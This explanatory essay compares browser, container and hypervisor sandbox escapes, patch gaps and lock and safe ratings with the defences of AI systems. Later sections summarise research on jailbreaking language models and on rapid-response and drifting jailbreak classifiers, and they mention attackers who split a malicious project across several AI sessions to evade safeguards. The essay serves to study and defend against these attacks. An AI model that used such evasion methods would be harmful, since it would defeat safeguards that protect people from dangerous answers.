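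Containers are a common way to run many programs on one server. Each program gets its own view of the files and the network, but they all share the server's kernel, the core of the operating system. A tool called runc sets up the containers for Docker and many similar products. Its maintainers disclosed flaws that could let a program break out of its container in February 2019, January 2024 and November 2025, with three announced at once in the last case. These disclosures are comparable to Chrome's bug fixes rather than its zero-days, because they record flaws found, not attacks. Because this one small tool is used almost everywhere, a flaw in it can weaken the isolation of all the containers that depend on it.

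A virtual machine provides more thorough separation. It imitates an entire computer with its own operating system, and a program called a hypervisor keeps it apart from others on the same hardware. Cloud companies rely on this to put competing customers on one server. But in March 2025, Broadcom, the owner of VMware, fixed three flaws in the ESXi hypervisor that attackers were already exploiting. An attacker with full control of one virtual machine could use them to reach the hypervisor, and from there the other machines on the server. Charrier and colleagues include VMware among the vendors that attackers keep returning to, because a virtualization platform is so valuable to them. *Stable Channel Update for ChromeOS / ChromeOS Flex* (Menezes, 2026) lists two more virtual machine escapes, which Google fixed in its laptop operating system, ChromeOS, in November 2026.

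Engineers generally accept, with good reason, that a sandbox is weaker the more trusted code the confined program can reach. That makes Java the weakest of these designs, followed by containers and then virtual machines. The counts of recorded escapes don't prove this ranking, because a low count may mean either that a sandbox is strong or that few people have tried to escape it. Java applets ran in hundreds of millions of browsers and attracted attackers accordingly, while an attacker who wants to practise on a hypervisor first needs a foothold inside one of its virtual machines.

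### A contest and a stockpile

Attempts are at least public at Pwn2Own, a contest that began in 2007 in which researchers attack fully updated products in front of judges. The organisers report failures as well as successes. In 2009, contestants broke into other browsers but not Chrome. In 2012, a team from the French company Vupen became the first to break into Chrome at the contest, and its attack also escaped the sandbox. In 2017, a team that tried Chrome ran out of time, while two teams escaped from VMware's desktop virtual machines. At the Vancouver contest in 2024, Manfred Paul broke into the renderers of Chrome and Edge but showed a full sandbox escape only for Firefox. The ESXi hypervisor was first broken at the contest in Berlin in May 2025, two months after the real attacks became public.

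Every one of these products was up to date, and specialists still eventually got through most of them. Dividing successes by attempts would not give the products' failure rate, though, because contestants work on their exploits for weeks or months beforehand and usually enter only when they have something that works. The results therefore leave out attempts that failed before the contest. Prizes also influence which products people attack, and researchers who can make more by selling an exploit privately may not enter.

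Private sales raise the question of how many flaws attackers hold in reserve. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the American research organisation RAND, examined more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016 that were held by a private group. On average, an exploit and its underlying flaw stayed out of public view for 6.9 years after the group discovered them. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found only about 5.7 percent of the flaws in a stockpile.

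RAND counts from when somebody finds a flaw, while the 13 years for Chrome's old flaw run from when the faulty code was added, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Both are long enough to undermine the idea that a year without a known break proves much.

As a rough estimate, if five escapes come to light each year after an average of 6.9 years in private hands, then about 35 (5 × 6.9) would be in private hands at any moment. The real number could be very different, because RAND's collection came from one source, covered many kinds of software and not only sandboxes, and ended before AI tools began to clear out old bugs. But even if the average lifetime has fallen to one year, the number of secret escapes at any moment would be about the same as the number investigators discover in a year.

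### What the counts miss

Spies have good reason to use an exploit sparingly, since each use could expose it. Of the 58 zero-days in 2023 whose motive Google could identify, 48 were used for espionage, according to Android Central. In 2025, for the first time, Charrier and colleagues attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spying tools, than to traditional state espionage groups. These vendors lose a product whenever an exploit becomes public.

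Attackers have also become better at hiding, as Charrier and colleagues say about browsers right after suggesting that hardening works. Detected attacks would fall whether attackers had given up or had learned to cover their tracks. The shift towards flaws in operating systems and devices gives some independent support to the hardening explanation, because attackers wouldn't take a less direct route if the direct one were still easy, but it doesn't show how much of the fall in detected attacks reflects a fall in actual attacks.

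Detection also varies between products. Most routers and similar equipment at the edge of a company's network can't run the software that detects intruders on ordinary computers. Charrier and colleagues counted 14 zero-days in such devices in 2025 and think the figure is probably too low. Differences in zero-day counts between browsers and network equipment therefore partly reflect how closely defenders can watch each.

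Some errors instead make attacks look more common than they are. The count for mobile operating systems rose from 9 in 2024 to 15 in 2025, partly because investigators recovered more complete chains, several of which contained three or more flaws. One attack may therefore add three to the total. Its flaws may also be counted in different years. Those in the Qualcomm chain have identifiers from 2023, 2024 and 2025.

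Nobody counts attempts to escape browser sandboxes, and browser makers can't, because an attacker can practise offline on his own copy of Chrome. Five escapes in a year could therefore mean that five skilled teams tried and all succeeded, or that a thousand tried and nearly all gave up. The sandbox would be much stronger in the second case, but the published record would be the same.

### The rate the data support

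A reader can expect investigators to discover several new escapes each year in real attacks on a widely used browser with a full-time security team, rewards for outside researchers and a design built around containment. The best available figure is at least five in 2025, but it comes from a single year's analysis, so "several" is safer than "five". Chrome's tally of eight to ten zero-days a year is steadier, but it mostly measures how often attackers get into the sandbox.

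We can't use these data to estimate how likely a given attempt is to succeed, how likely a given user is to become a victim, or how many holes remain. The data also can't show that a sandbox with fewer recorded escapes is safer than Chrome's. We shouldn't use "several a year" as a forecast for an AI classifier either, because a classifier has different attackers and has to judge meaning. The record does show that a barrier can leak and still deserve to be called a sandbox.

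AI developers could get better data on the number of attempts, because they can log jailbreak attempts on a hosted service. The logs would miss attempts that nobody recognised, but they could still provide a reasonable estimate of how many tries an attacker makes for each success, a figure the browser record has never included.

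## Comparing how fast flaws are found and fixed

To compare a sandbox with an AI safeguard, we need to know how quickly defenders fix flaws in each and what a fix achieves, as well as how many escapes occur. An attacker can do far more with a flaw in a month than in a day, and counts of escapes don't show how long each flaw stayed open.

### From discovery to restart

Google divides the life of a security flaw in Chrome into five stages. Someone finds the flaw, the security team triages the report, a developer fixes the code, Google releases an update, and the user restarts the browser. Triage means deciding whether a report describes a real flaw, how serious it is and who should repair it.

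The time it takes to find a flaw varies most. The sandbox flaw that Google found in early 2026 had been in the code for over 13 years. By contrast, Google now runs AI tools every 24 hours on the changes its developers submit, and in May 2026 these tools stopped more than 20 flaws from reaching users.

Triage used to take a person from five minutes to more than half an hour per report. Google has automated much of it. Software discards spam and duplicates, tries to reproduce the flaw on the affected systems, identifies when it entered the code, and assigns it to a developer. AI agents then propose several repairs, another agent picks the best, and others write tests for it, which can save weeks of a developer's time. A human developer reviews the result.

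Google says that triaging a flaw, fixing it, testing the fix and releasing it takes one to two days in total. This presumably refers to urgent fixes, which Google merges directly into the version people are using, because it also says that fixes typically take weeks to reach that version by the ordinary route.

The last stage depends on the user. Chrome downloads updates silently, but the old code keeps running until the browser restarts, and people with many open tabs put that off. Google has started to reduce this delay. On Macs, where a program often keeps running after its last window closes, Chrome 150 restarts itself when the last window closes if an update is waiting. Company administrators can set a time limit after which the browser restarts anyway. Google is also developing a way to replace parts of Chrome while it runs, so that most updates wouldn't need a full restart.

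### The patch gap

Chrome is built from public source code, so once a developer adds a fix, anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and protecting users. Security engineers call an attack on a public flaw an N-day, where N is the number of days since the flaw became known.

Before September 2026, developers worked on each major version of Chrome for four weeks and then stabilised it for another four, according to *Chrome Release Cycle*, documentation from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. A fix that followed this schedule would therefore have reached users four to eight weeks after it became public.

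Google has shortened the time between Chrome updates in steps. It began releasing major versions every four weeks in 2021 and security updates every week in 2023 (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026, *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle*). Since Chrome 153 came out on 8 September 2026, Google has released major versions every two weeks. *Fresher features, faster fixes* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) explains that shorter cycles make it easier to manage the many patches that AI tools and outside researchers now produce. By July 2026, Google was also piloting two security updates a week.

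If a fix is ready on a random day, it waits three and a half days on average for a weekly update, and less than two days if there are two updates a week. With two a week, the user's delay in restarting Chrome may well be the longest part of the gap. Companies that can't keep up with the two-week cycle can use a version of Chrome with a slower release cycle, but Google advises them to put most of their staff on the faster one because it is more secure.

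### How soon attackers arrive

Whether a few days is fast enough depends on how quickly attackers exploit flaws. Security companies publish figures for this, called time to exploit, but they measure it in different ways.

The newest figures come from CrowdStrike. Among the exploited flaws it observed that had a published working demonstration, attackers struck 91 percent within 48 hours, and the fastest took 35 minutes (Cerrudo, 2026, *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds*). Rapid7 tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers began to exploit between July and September 2026. Exploitation came an average of three days after public disclosure, with 71 percent of it in the first week (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

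VulnCheck, a company that lists exploited flaws, reports a much longer time. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers 495 flaws added to the list in the first half of the year. The median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. About 23 percent of the flaws had evidence of exploitation on or before the day of publication, compared with 29 percent in 2025.

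Google's security consultancy Mandiant estimated that the mean time to exploit a flaw was minus seven days in 2025, which Kutscher (2026) interprets in *M-Trends 2026* to mean that attackers routinely get in before a patch exists. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and minus one in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Another company, Flashpoint, calculated that time to exploit fell from 745 days in 2020 to 44 in 2025, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Time to Exploit Plummets as N-Day Flaws Dominate*.

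These figures can all be right. A few long-running zero-days can pull the mean below zero even when most flaws are first exploited after the patch. Suppose attackers first exploit five flaws, two of them 60 and 10 days before the patch and the other three 2, 10 and 23 days after it. The mean is minus seven days, but the median is plus two, and prompt patching would have helped with three of the five. VulnCheck's list also includes old flaws that attackers have only recently started to use, which lengthens its median, while CrowdStrike's figure covers only flaws with a published demonstration.

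These measures leave out flaws that nobody is known to have exploited, which are the great majority. They show only how fast attackers exploit the flaws they do attack, and a typical flaw may never be attacked. But all three series that cover more than one year fell, so attackers have probably become faster.

Many organisations are slower than that. Moody's, the credit rating company, found that the median time to patch was 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting and 107 days for others (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). The data cover flaws disclosed in the two years to February 2026, so they miss any later improvement. The US government's cybersecurity agency now recommends patching the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days. Chrome is patched much faster than most software because Google delivers the update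 itself and the user only has to restart the browser.

### More flaws found than fixed

In 2026, AI tools changed the first stage more than the others. By March, Google had received more reports of Chrome flaws than in all of 2025, and it changed its reward programme to favour flaws that its own tools were not finding. Chrome versions 149 and 150 then included the 1,072 security fixes mentioned earlier.

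Software in general had a similar year. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that by mid-November, the bodies that number security flaws had recorded over 100,000 new ones, more than twice the total for 2025, and that VulnCheck attributed most of them to researchers working with AI. According to Garrity, the number of newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 was 1.4 percent of the number published, down from a peak of 2.7 percent in late 2023. Attacks didn't drop, since exploited flaws rose by 10 percent on the previous six months, but the share fell because published flaws rose by 45 percent. Flaws found with AI were about as likely to be exploited as any others, with 14 confirmed cases out of 1,061. Some of the newest flaws will be exploited later, since exploitation can start months or years after publication.

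Fixing flaws is harder than finding them for projects without Google's staff. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that seven months later, VulnCheck counted only 217 flaws as fixed despite thousands of reports. The count comes from Anthropic's public ledger. According to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026), the ledger listed 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public, and had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since September.

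Dividing 217 by 37,966 would make the record look worse than it is, partly because many findings are unconfirmed. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that staff had been able to check only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by hand, and calls this manual checking the bottleneck. Some candidates will turn out to be harmless. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe security flaws. The ledger also covers only the flaws that Anthropic itself reports to open-source projects. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Even so, 15 fixes in about two months is very few, which suggests that the volunteers who maintain open-source software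 can't fix flaws as fast as AI finds them.

Vendors will soon have less time to fix flaws. Zorz (2026) reports in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* that Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, will publish details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not it has been fixed, and will shorten this to 30 days in 2028. A deadline puts pressure on slow vendors, but when a vendor misses it, attackers learn about the flaw while users still have no patch.

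### Whether the supply runs out

If a program has a limited number of flaws, each fix leaves fewer for attackers, and the program should become safer with age. Ozment and Schechter tested this in *Milk or Wine* (2006) by following OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security, through 7.5 years and 15 versions. Of the flaws reported, 62 percent were already in the code at the start of that period. Reports of these old flaws became less frequent over the years, so they seemed to be running out, but slowly. Half of them survived for at least 2.6 years.

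A later study, *The Tip of the Iceberg* (Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2020), was less encouraging. It examined the large collection of programs in Debian, a version of Linux, and found no clear evidence that fixing flaws slowed the discovery of new ones. Neither study could directly measure how many flaws were left to find, because the number of reports also depends on how hard people look.

New code also adds flaws. Suppose a program's developers add 100 flaws a year, and searchers find and fix a tenth of the flaws present each year. The number of flaws will settle at 1,000, because a tenth of 1,000 is 100. If better tools let searchers find and fix half of the flaws each year, it will settle at 200. The program is then much safer, but searchers still fix 100 flaws a year, so we can't tell from the yearly number of fixes how many flaws remain. Fixes should exceed 100 a year only while the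 number of flaws is falling from 1,000 to 200.

Chrome's surge in 2026 could be a burst of this kind. If it is, and Google keeps searching as hard, the number of fixes should eventually drop. It had not clearly dropped by October, when a single version still contained hundreds of fixes.

AI may also make each fix more valuable. Going by RAND's older figures, outsiders seldom found the flaws in a private stockpile, so a typical fix didn't remove any flaw that a given attacker held. If attackers and defenders now run similar tools on the same public code, they will probably find the same flaws more often.

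### Removing a whole class of flaws

Google also tries to make some kinds of flaw impossible, or at least useless to an attacker. Most of Chrome is written in C++, a programming language that leaves much of the memory management to the programmer. One common mistake is use-after-free, in which a program releases a piece of memory but later uses it as if it were still reserved. An attacker who has put something else there in the meantime may be able to take control of the program.

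A developer can fix one such mistake by correcting the line of code. MiraclePtr, which Google built for Chrome, protects against many at once. It tracks the remaining references to a piece of memory and doesn't let the program reuse that memory until they are gone, so the hotel can't give out the room while an old key is still around. The mistake stays in the code, but an attacker can no longer do much with it. Google credits MiraclePtr with a major reduction in flaws of this type. A related project aims to neutralise up to 90 percent of them in the main part of Chrome's graphics process, with some loss of speed.

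Google expects such measures to bring diminishing returns within a few years because runtime checks slow the program down. In the long term, it plans to write new components in Rust, a language whose compiler rejects most memory mistakes before the program runs. It is starting with the parts that have had the most flaws, such as those that read images and fonts.

Even eliminating memory mistakes entirely would leave attackers with plenty of flaws to use. These mistakes accounted for roughly 35 percent of the zero-days that Charrier and colleagues counted in 2025. Many of the others, especially in business products, came from missing permission checks or faulty designs, which a safer language wouldn't catch. But removing a whole class of flaws also removes those that nobody has found yet and some of those that attackers keep secret, which fixing flaws one at a time can't guarantee.

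### What a repair does for an AI safeguard

A hosted classifier runs on the developer's own servers, so a new version protects every conversation as soon as the developer switches to it, and no customer has to restart anything. Anthropic repaired a classifier for Fable 5 this way in June 2026. The developer also doesn't need to publish the code beforehand, so outsiders can't study the fix while customers wait for it. The patch gap, which has taken Google years to shorten, almost disappears. This holds only while the developer runs the model, since nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded.

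Refusal training is slower to repair because retraining a leading model is expensive. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) notes that the safety training of models in use often lags the latest jailbreaks by months or more. The paper recommends a separate classifier, partly because a developer can update it much more often.

But a repair to an AI safeguard achieves less than a repair in Chrome. Correcting a memory mistake removes it, whereas training a classifier to recognise a jailbreak leaves the model able to produce the same dangerous answer, and an attacker needs only a request that the classifier doesn't recognise. The equivalent of switching to Rust would be to remove the ability from the model, which developers can't yet do reliably. So how well an update works depends on how much it covers beyond the examples that prompted it.

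Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Rapid Response*. Because people had publicly broken a run of new defences within hours of release, the researchers proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block them quickly instead of trying to build a defence that never fails. They tested six known jailbreak strategies on three language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a classifier checking the requests. The defender saw one successful example of each strategy. Another language model then attempted 1,000 imitations of each, aimed at different harmful requests, and the researchers retrained the classifier on these together with harmless requests.

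The success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for new attacks using the same strategies, and by a factor of more than 15 for altered versions of the strategies, which the classifier had not seen. The retrained classifier blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before. Most of the benefit came from the imitations. Attacks of both kinds succeeded 12 percent of the time on average without them, and about 1.3 percent of the time with all of them. A simpler method, in which a language model wrote text patterns to block, worked well against the same strategies but much less well against the altered ones, a problem antivirus vendors have long had with byte patterns.

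The drop from 240 to 15 matters because real attackers alter their methods. Suppose a jailbreak worked 60 percent of the time before the update. A fifteenfold cut leaves 4 percent, so an attacker who makes 50 attempts should still expect two successes. The researchers had also prepared the altered versions in advance. An attacker who probes the updated classifier and adjusts to it could do better, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows how the response system works might design attacks around it.

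Piet and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. They trained a small language model on the first month's data to tell the two apart, then left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 percent to 5.5 percent over the next nine months.

Retraining it every week prevented most of this decline. With each detector set to wrongly flag one harmless request in a thousand, the unchanged detector missed about 42 jailbreaks in a thousand over the whole period, and the retrained one missed about three. The retraining needed no new human labels. The detector labelled each week's requests itself and was retrained on those labels, and it did as well as a version retrained on labels from people. This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. It also required enough human labels at the start. When those covered only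 a week, the detector retrained on its own labels did worse than the one retrained on human labels.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from only 76 texts on one website, which the researchers sampled according to the site's votes and combined with different harmful requests. They therefore often tested the detector on an old jailbreak with a new request attached. They also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector, and they left out attacks spread over several messages. Pogorelec reports that some attackers tracked by Rapid7 did spread their work out, dividing a malicious project among several AI sessions to evade safeguards.

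The method also failed when the jailbreaks changed abruptly. Piet and colleagues tried it on two kinds of automated attack absent from their data, and it caught only 10 percent and 14 percent of the successful attempts. They had built a second system for such cases, which judges jailbreaks by their effect instead of their wording. It takes requests that drew a harmful answer, separates the suspected jailbreak from the question, and tries the jailbreak on ten other harmful questions. If the answers include at least five kinds of harm, it reports a universal jailbreak. This system caught 51 percent and 79 percent of the successful attempts. It did worse than the retrained detector on familiar jailbreaks, so the researchers suggest using it to find new ones to train the detector on.

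It can do this only after the model has given somebody a harmful answer. Because the patch gap is nearly closed, most of the remaining exposure comes before the developer notices a jailbreak. Browser makers would call a flaw at this stage a zero-day. Peng and colleagues think rapid response suits misuse that takes many exchanges, or where each failure does little damage, because the developer then has a chance to step in. They warn that rapid response alone may not be enough if a single answer could cause great harm.

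## Learning from how locks are rated and defeated

Buyers of good doors and safes pay for minutes of delay, which testing laboratories measure. Manufacturers don't promise that nobody can break in. Arbonia's *Burglar resistance*, a manufacturer's guide for customers, explains that a burglar-resistant door isn't "burglar-proof" and that opening one is only a question of time, the type of burglar and the tools.

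### Minutes, tools and an assumed burglar

In the United States, many safes carry a rating from UL, a testing company formerly called Underwriters Laboratories. A TL-15 safe must withstand attack with tools for 15 minutes and a TL-30 for 30. This rated resistance time counts only the time when a tool is touching the safe, according to Safe and Vault Store, a retailer, so a real burglary takes longer. The safe fails if the testers open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole through it, as Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification* explains. The testers also get power saws and cutting wheels for a TL-30.

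Unlike most burglars, the testers have the manufacturer's blueprints, and Safe and Vault Store notes that they can take a safe apart beforehand to see how it works. But an ordinary TL-15 or TL-30 rating covers only the door and front face, according to UL's (2009) list of classes. A buyer who expects burglars to reach the back needs a class marked "X6", for which testers attack all six sides.

EN 1627 is a similar European scheme for doors, windows and shutters. It has six resistance classes, each based on a different hypothetical burglar. The burglar descriptions in the table come from BFH's *Testing services for burglary resistance*, a page from a Swiss university laboratory, and the minutes come from Okna.ua, a window trade site. The total test time is longer because it includes breaks and tool changes.

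| Class | Assumed burglar | Resistance time | Total test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **RC1** | Opportunist using bodily force and small tools | None set | None set |
| **RC2** | Opportunist with simple hand tools | 3 minutes | 15 minutes |
| **RC3** | Burglar with a crowbar and hand drill | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| **RC4** | Experienced burglar with an axe and battery drill | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
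| **RC5** | Very experienced burglar with power tools | 15 minutes | 40 minutes |
| **RC6** | Very experienced burglar with heavy power tools | 20 minutes | 50 minutes |

A break-in time means little unless we know which tools were used. A door that holds for three minutes against a screwdriver may last only seconds against an angle grinder. ESSA, a European industry association, therefore distinguishes standards that rely on time alone from those that also assess risk. The European standard for safes, EN 1143-1, combines time and tools in one score. The laboratory multiplies the minutes of work with each tool by a number that reflects the tool's power, then adds a fixed amount for the difficulty of obtaining and carrying the tool. With invented values, eight minutes with a tool weighted 5, plus a fixed 10, gives 8 × 5 + 10 = 50 points.

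A rating can also leave out the attack that burglars prefer. EN 1627 does not directly cover lock picking. The British committee voted against the 2021 version because it believed the tests missed known British burglary methods, specifically attacks on locks, and that different laboratories might not get the same results. Britain had to publish the standard anyway, so BSI's *Pedestrian doorsets, windows, curtain walling, grilles and shutters* (2021) has a foreword that sets out these objections and directs readers to a British alternative.

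Even a rated safe depends on someone arriving in time to stop a break-in. US federal regulations (eCFR) require an office that keeps Top Secret papers in an approved container to also have a cleared employee inspect the container every two hours, or to install an alarm that brings someone within 15 minutes.

### The Great Lock Controversy

Victorian lockmakers instead advertised their locks as perfect. For decades, the London firm Bramah displayed a padlock in its shop window and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could make a tool to open it. Its rival Chubb sold a "detector" lock that showed when somebody had tried to pick it. An 1851 newspaper item reprinted by the magazine Cabinet (2006) recalled that people had thought both makers' locks "quite as impregnable as Gibraltar".

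That summer, during the Great Exhibition in London, the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs opened both. Hobbs and Dodd reprint a letter in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* from eleven witnesses who saw him take 25 minutes to open a Chubb lock on a door that protected valuable papers. He relocked it in seven. Three arbitrators allowed him 30 days alone with the Bramah padlock, and he opened it in 51 hours spread over 16 days. They found the lock undamaged and awarded him the money.

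Bramah paid but protested that nobody had watched Hobbs work, and that he had fixed equipment around the lock that a burglar could not have used on an iron door without being discovered. The firm also pointed out that the padlock was about 40 years old and inferior to its current ones. These complaints were reasonable, but the contest still produced something like a rating. Hobbs, who was exceptionally skilled and worked without interruption, took 25 minutes to open one lock and 51 hours, about 120 times as long, to open another with the same reputation for perfection. The second lock could have been useful to a bank with a night watchman, who would have had many hours to catch a burglar working on it.

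*Spectacles of Security* (Churchill, 2015) describes how lockmakers went on advertising "unpickable" locks long after the contests. In 1862, the lockmaker Edwin Cotterill argued that it was too late to dispute the security of his lock, which Hobbs had failed to open within 24 hours eight years earlier. But these claims became less convincing each time a lock was defeated, and some people came to think that locks would have to keep improving as burglars did. Chubb's sales still roughly doubled over the decade, despite its defeat.

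Burglars rarely picked locks. George Price, a safe-maker, examined 36 safe-breakings in the 1860s and found that thieves had picked the lock in only two. The gang that stole gold from the South-Eastern Railway in 1855 opened Chubb locks with copied keys. In 1865, burglars at a jeweller's shop in Cornhill, London, forced the door of the safe. Churchill argues that the lock-picking contests contributed to this weakness by keeping manufacturers so focused on locks that they neglected the rest of the safe. An AI developer could make the same mistake by testing a safeguard mainly against one well-known kind of jailbreak.

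### Whether to publish a weakness

*The Times* worried in 1851 that a taste for lock-picking would spread to the wrong people. Hobbs and Dodd answered this kind of objection in their book two years later, arguing that thieves already knew more about their trade than locksmiths could teach them, so secrecy mostly kept honest owners ignorant.

The argument returned in January 2003, when the computer scientist Matt Blaze made public a weakness in master-keyed locks. In these systems, each door in a building has its own key, and a master key opens every door. Blaze (2003), in *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability*, warned that anyone with a key to one door could make the master key with little skill and without leaving evidence. Nearly every master-keyed system had the weakness, and the safest remedy was to give up master keys.

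Locksmiths wrote angrily to Blaze, many complaining both that everyone already knew about the method and that it was too dangerous to publish. In *Keep it secret, stupid!* (2003), he replied that the trade had apparently known about it for over half a century without warning its customers. Better designs existed but had failed in the market because customers did not know why they needed them. According to eWeek's *To Tell or Not to Tell*, criminals had also known about the method for decades.

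The trade's view had some logic. Sassaman (2003) explained in *Master Key Copying Revealed (Matt Blaze of ATT Labs)* that people in physical security generally did not consider users the best judges of the threats they faced, and that some users do not need a high-security lock. Publication also created a practical problem, because a school can't replace hundreds of locks in the week a newspaper prints the story, and a prankster may read it before the caretaker does.

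Blaze had tried to allow for this by quietly telling the lock trade, the police and security specialists some months before. He went public when he saw signs that the details were circulating anyway. For those who had to keep master keys, he suggested separate systems for different floors or departments, so that a forged key would open only part of the building. On the evidence, he was right to publish, because secrecy had not kept the method from criminals and had left customers buying the weaker design. The argument for delaying publication is strongest while a fix is on its way, and that period can be much shorter for a hosted AI classifier than for the locks in a school.

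### Which devices go with less burglary

Laboratory tests can't show whether locks prevent burglaries, because burglars may choose another house or find a window open. Tseloni, Thompson and colleagues (2016), in *The effectiveness of burglary security devices*, instead used four years of a national crime survey for England and Wales, from 2008/09 to 2011/12, to compare the devices in burgled homes with those in homes generally.

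Homes with no security devices made up 4.9 percent of all homes but 36.6 percent of burgled ones, about 7.5 times their share. Homes with window locks and strong door locks, but no other devices, had 0.59 times their share of burglaries. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives a protection factor of between 12 and 13. A factor of 1 would mean that homes with these locks were burgled at the same rate as homes with no devices.

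| Devices in the home | Factor against burglary with entry | Factor against attempted burglary |
|---|---|---|
| **Burglar alarm only** | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| **External lights only** | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| **Window and door locks** | 12.5 | 7.6 |
| **Window and door locks, external lights** | 34.4 | 13.9 |
| **Window and door locks, external and indoor lights** | 49.1 | 21.8 |
| **All of these and a burglar alarm** | 29.6 | 10.8 |

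Locks and lights together did much better than the sum of their separate effects. They plausibly help each other, because a lock keeps the burglar outside for longer and a light makes a neighbour more likely to see him there. *Research reveals best burglary deterrents, and identifies those most at risk* (Breese, 2019) again gives a factor of 49 for the four locks and lights, and reports that adding an alarm can reduce the protection.

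That last result is weaker than it looks in the table. The factor of 49.1 is based on 14 burgled homes in the sample and the factor of 29.6 on 24, out of similar numbers of homes, so chance could account for much of the difference. The study's highest factor, 139 for a set of six devices, is based on three burgled homes, and Tseloni and colleagues treat it as an outlier.

It is also hard to tell how much the devices themselves affected burglary. The survey recorded whether a home had them but not whether anyone used them. Some people may have bought an alarm after a burglary, and burgled homes are more likely to be burgled again. An alarm on an otherwise unprotected house may also lead a burglar to think there is something worth stealing. People who fit good locks may be more careful in other ways, or live in safer streets, which would make the locks look more effective than they are.

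Evidence from a change in Dutch building rules avoids some of these problems, because the rules required security in new homes whether or not the residents were careful. According to Tseloni and colleagues, Vollaard and van Ours found that burglary fell in areas with new housing and did not move to older, less protected houses. They estimated that the national burglary rate in 2010 was 5 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. That effect is much smaller than a factor of 49, partly because most Dutch homes were not new, but it is better evidence that locks prevent burglaries. Tseloni, Farrell and colleagues (2017), in *Domestic burglary drop and the security hypothesis*, also attribute the long fall in English and Welsh burglary partly to better security, based on several patterns in survey data going back to 1992.

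### When one method works on a whole model

Farrell, Tseloni and Tilley had earlier applied the same method to cars. No combination of devices had a protection factor above 25, and some combinations again did better than the individual devices would suggest. They considered central locking and electronic immobilisers especially important. An immobiliser stops the engine from starting unless it recognises an electronic code from the key. But newer cars are more likely to have an immobiliser, and their owners may park them in safer places, so comparing protected and unprotected cars has the same problem as comparing protected and unprotected houses.

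Kia and Hyundai unintentionally provided a better test in the United States. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurer-funded research body, found that immobilisers were standard on only 26 percent of the two companies' 2015 models, compared with 96 percent of other manufacturers'. The cars without immobilisers shared a weakness, and from 2021 videos on social media showed people how to exploit it.

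In Milwaukee, where the craze began, Kias and Hyundais made up about two-thirds of the cars stolen that year. Nationally, theft claims for the two makes rose from roughly one per thousand insured vehicles in the first half of 2020 to about eleven in the first half of 2023, according to the institute. The cars had been just as vulnerable in 2019, but fewer people knew the method then. Canada had required immobilisers in new cars since 2007 and largely escaped the craze, although Canadians could watch the same videos. This makes it difficult to blame the thefts on the videos alone.

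The security writer Bruce Schneier calls this kind of failure a class break, a break that works on every copy of a product, not just the one attacked. The master-key weakness was a milder case because, although it affected almost every system of its type, a thief had to repeat the attack at each building, starting with one of that building's keys. With the cars, one person's discovery worked on any car of a vulnerable model.

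In February 2023, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, announced that the companies would offer free anti-theft software for about 8.3 million cars. By then, it knew of at least 14 crashes and eight deaths connected with the thefts. Owners had to take their cars to a dealer, so protection spread slowly. The Highway Loss Data Institute later found that theft claims were 53 percent lower for cars with the update than for similar cars without it. The true effect could be somewhat larger or smaller, because owners in areas where thefts were common had more reason to get the update, and careful owners were more likely to get it.

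Vandalism claims were higher among the updated cars, probably because thieves still broke in before finding they could not drive away. The software roughly halved thefts, but enough of a problem remained that a group of state attorneys general demanded another repair. In December 2025, the companies agreed with them to offer free hardware protection as well, including for cars that already had the software.

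### What software can borrow from locks

AI developers could describe tests of their safeguards the way laboratories describe tests of locks and safes. A useful rating would state the attackers' skill, tools, inside knowledge and working time. The time red-teamers spend already serves as a rough measure of a safeguard's strength. The rating would also list the kinds of attack that nobody tried, so that buyers know what the test didn't cover. Giving different groups of customers access to different dangerous skills is the equivalent of using separate master-key systems.

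The ratings in minutes are harder to apply to AI safeguards. UL's testers start with the blueprints, so their figure already describes an informed attacker. Even burglars who know exactly how to open a TL-30 safe need at least 30 minutes for each one, or 50 hours for 100 safes. But if a red-teamer spends 50 hours finding a universal jailbreak and then posts it online, 100 other people may each need only a few minutes to use it. An AI safeguard therefore needs two figures, one for the first person to find a way through and another for everyone who learns of it afterwards.

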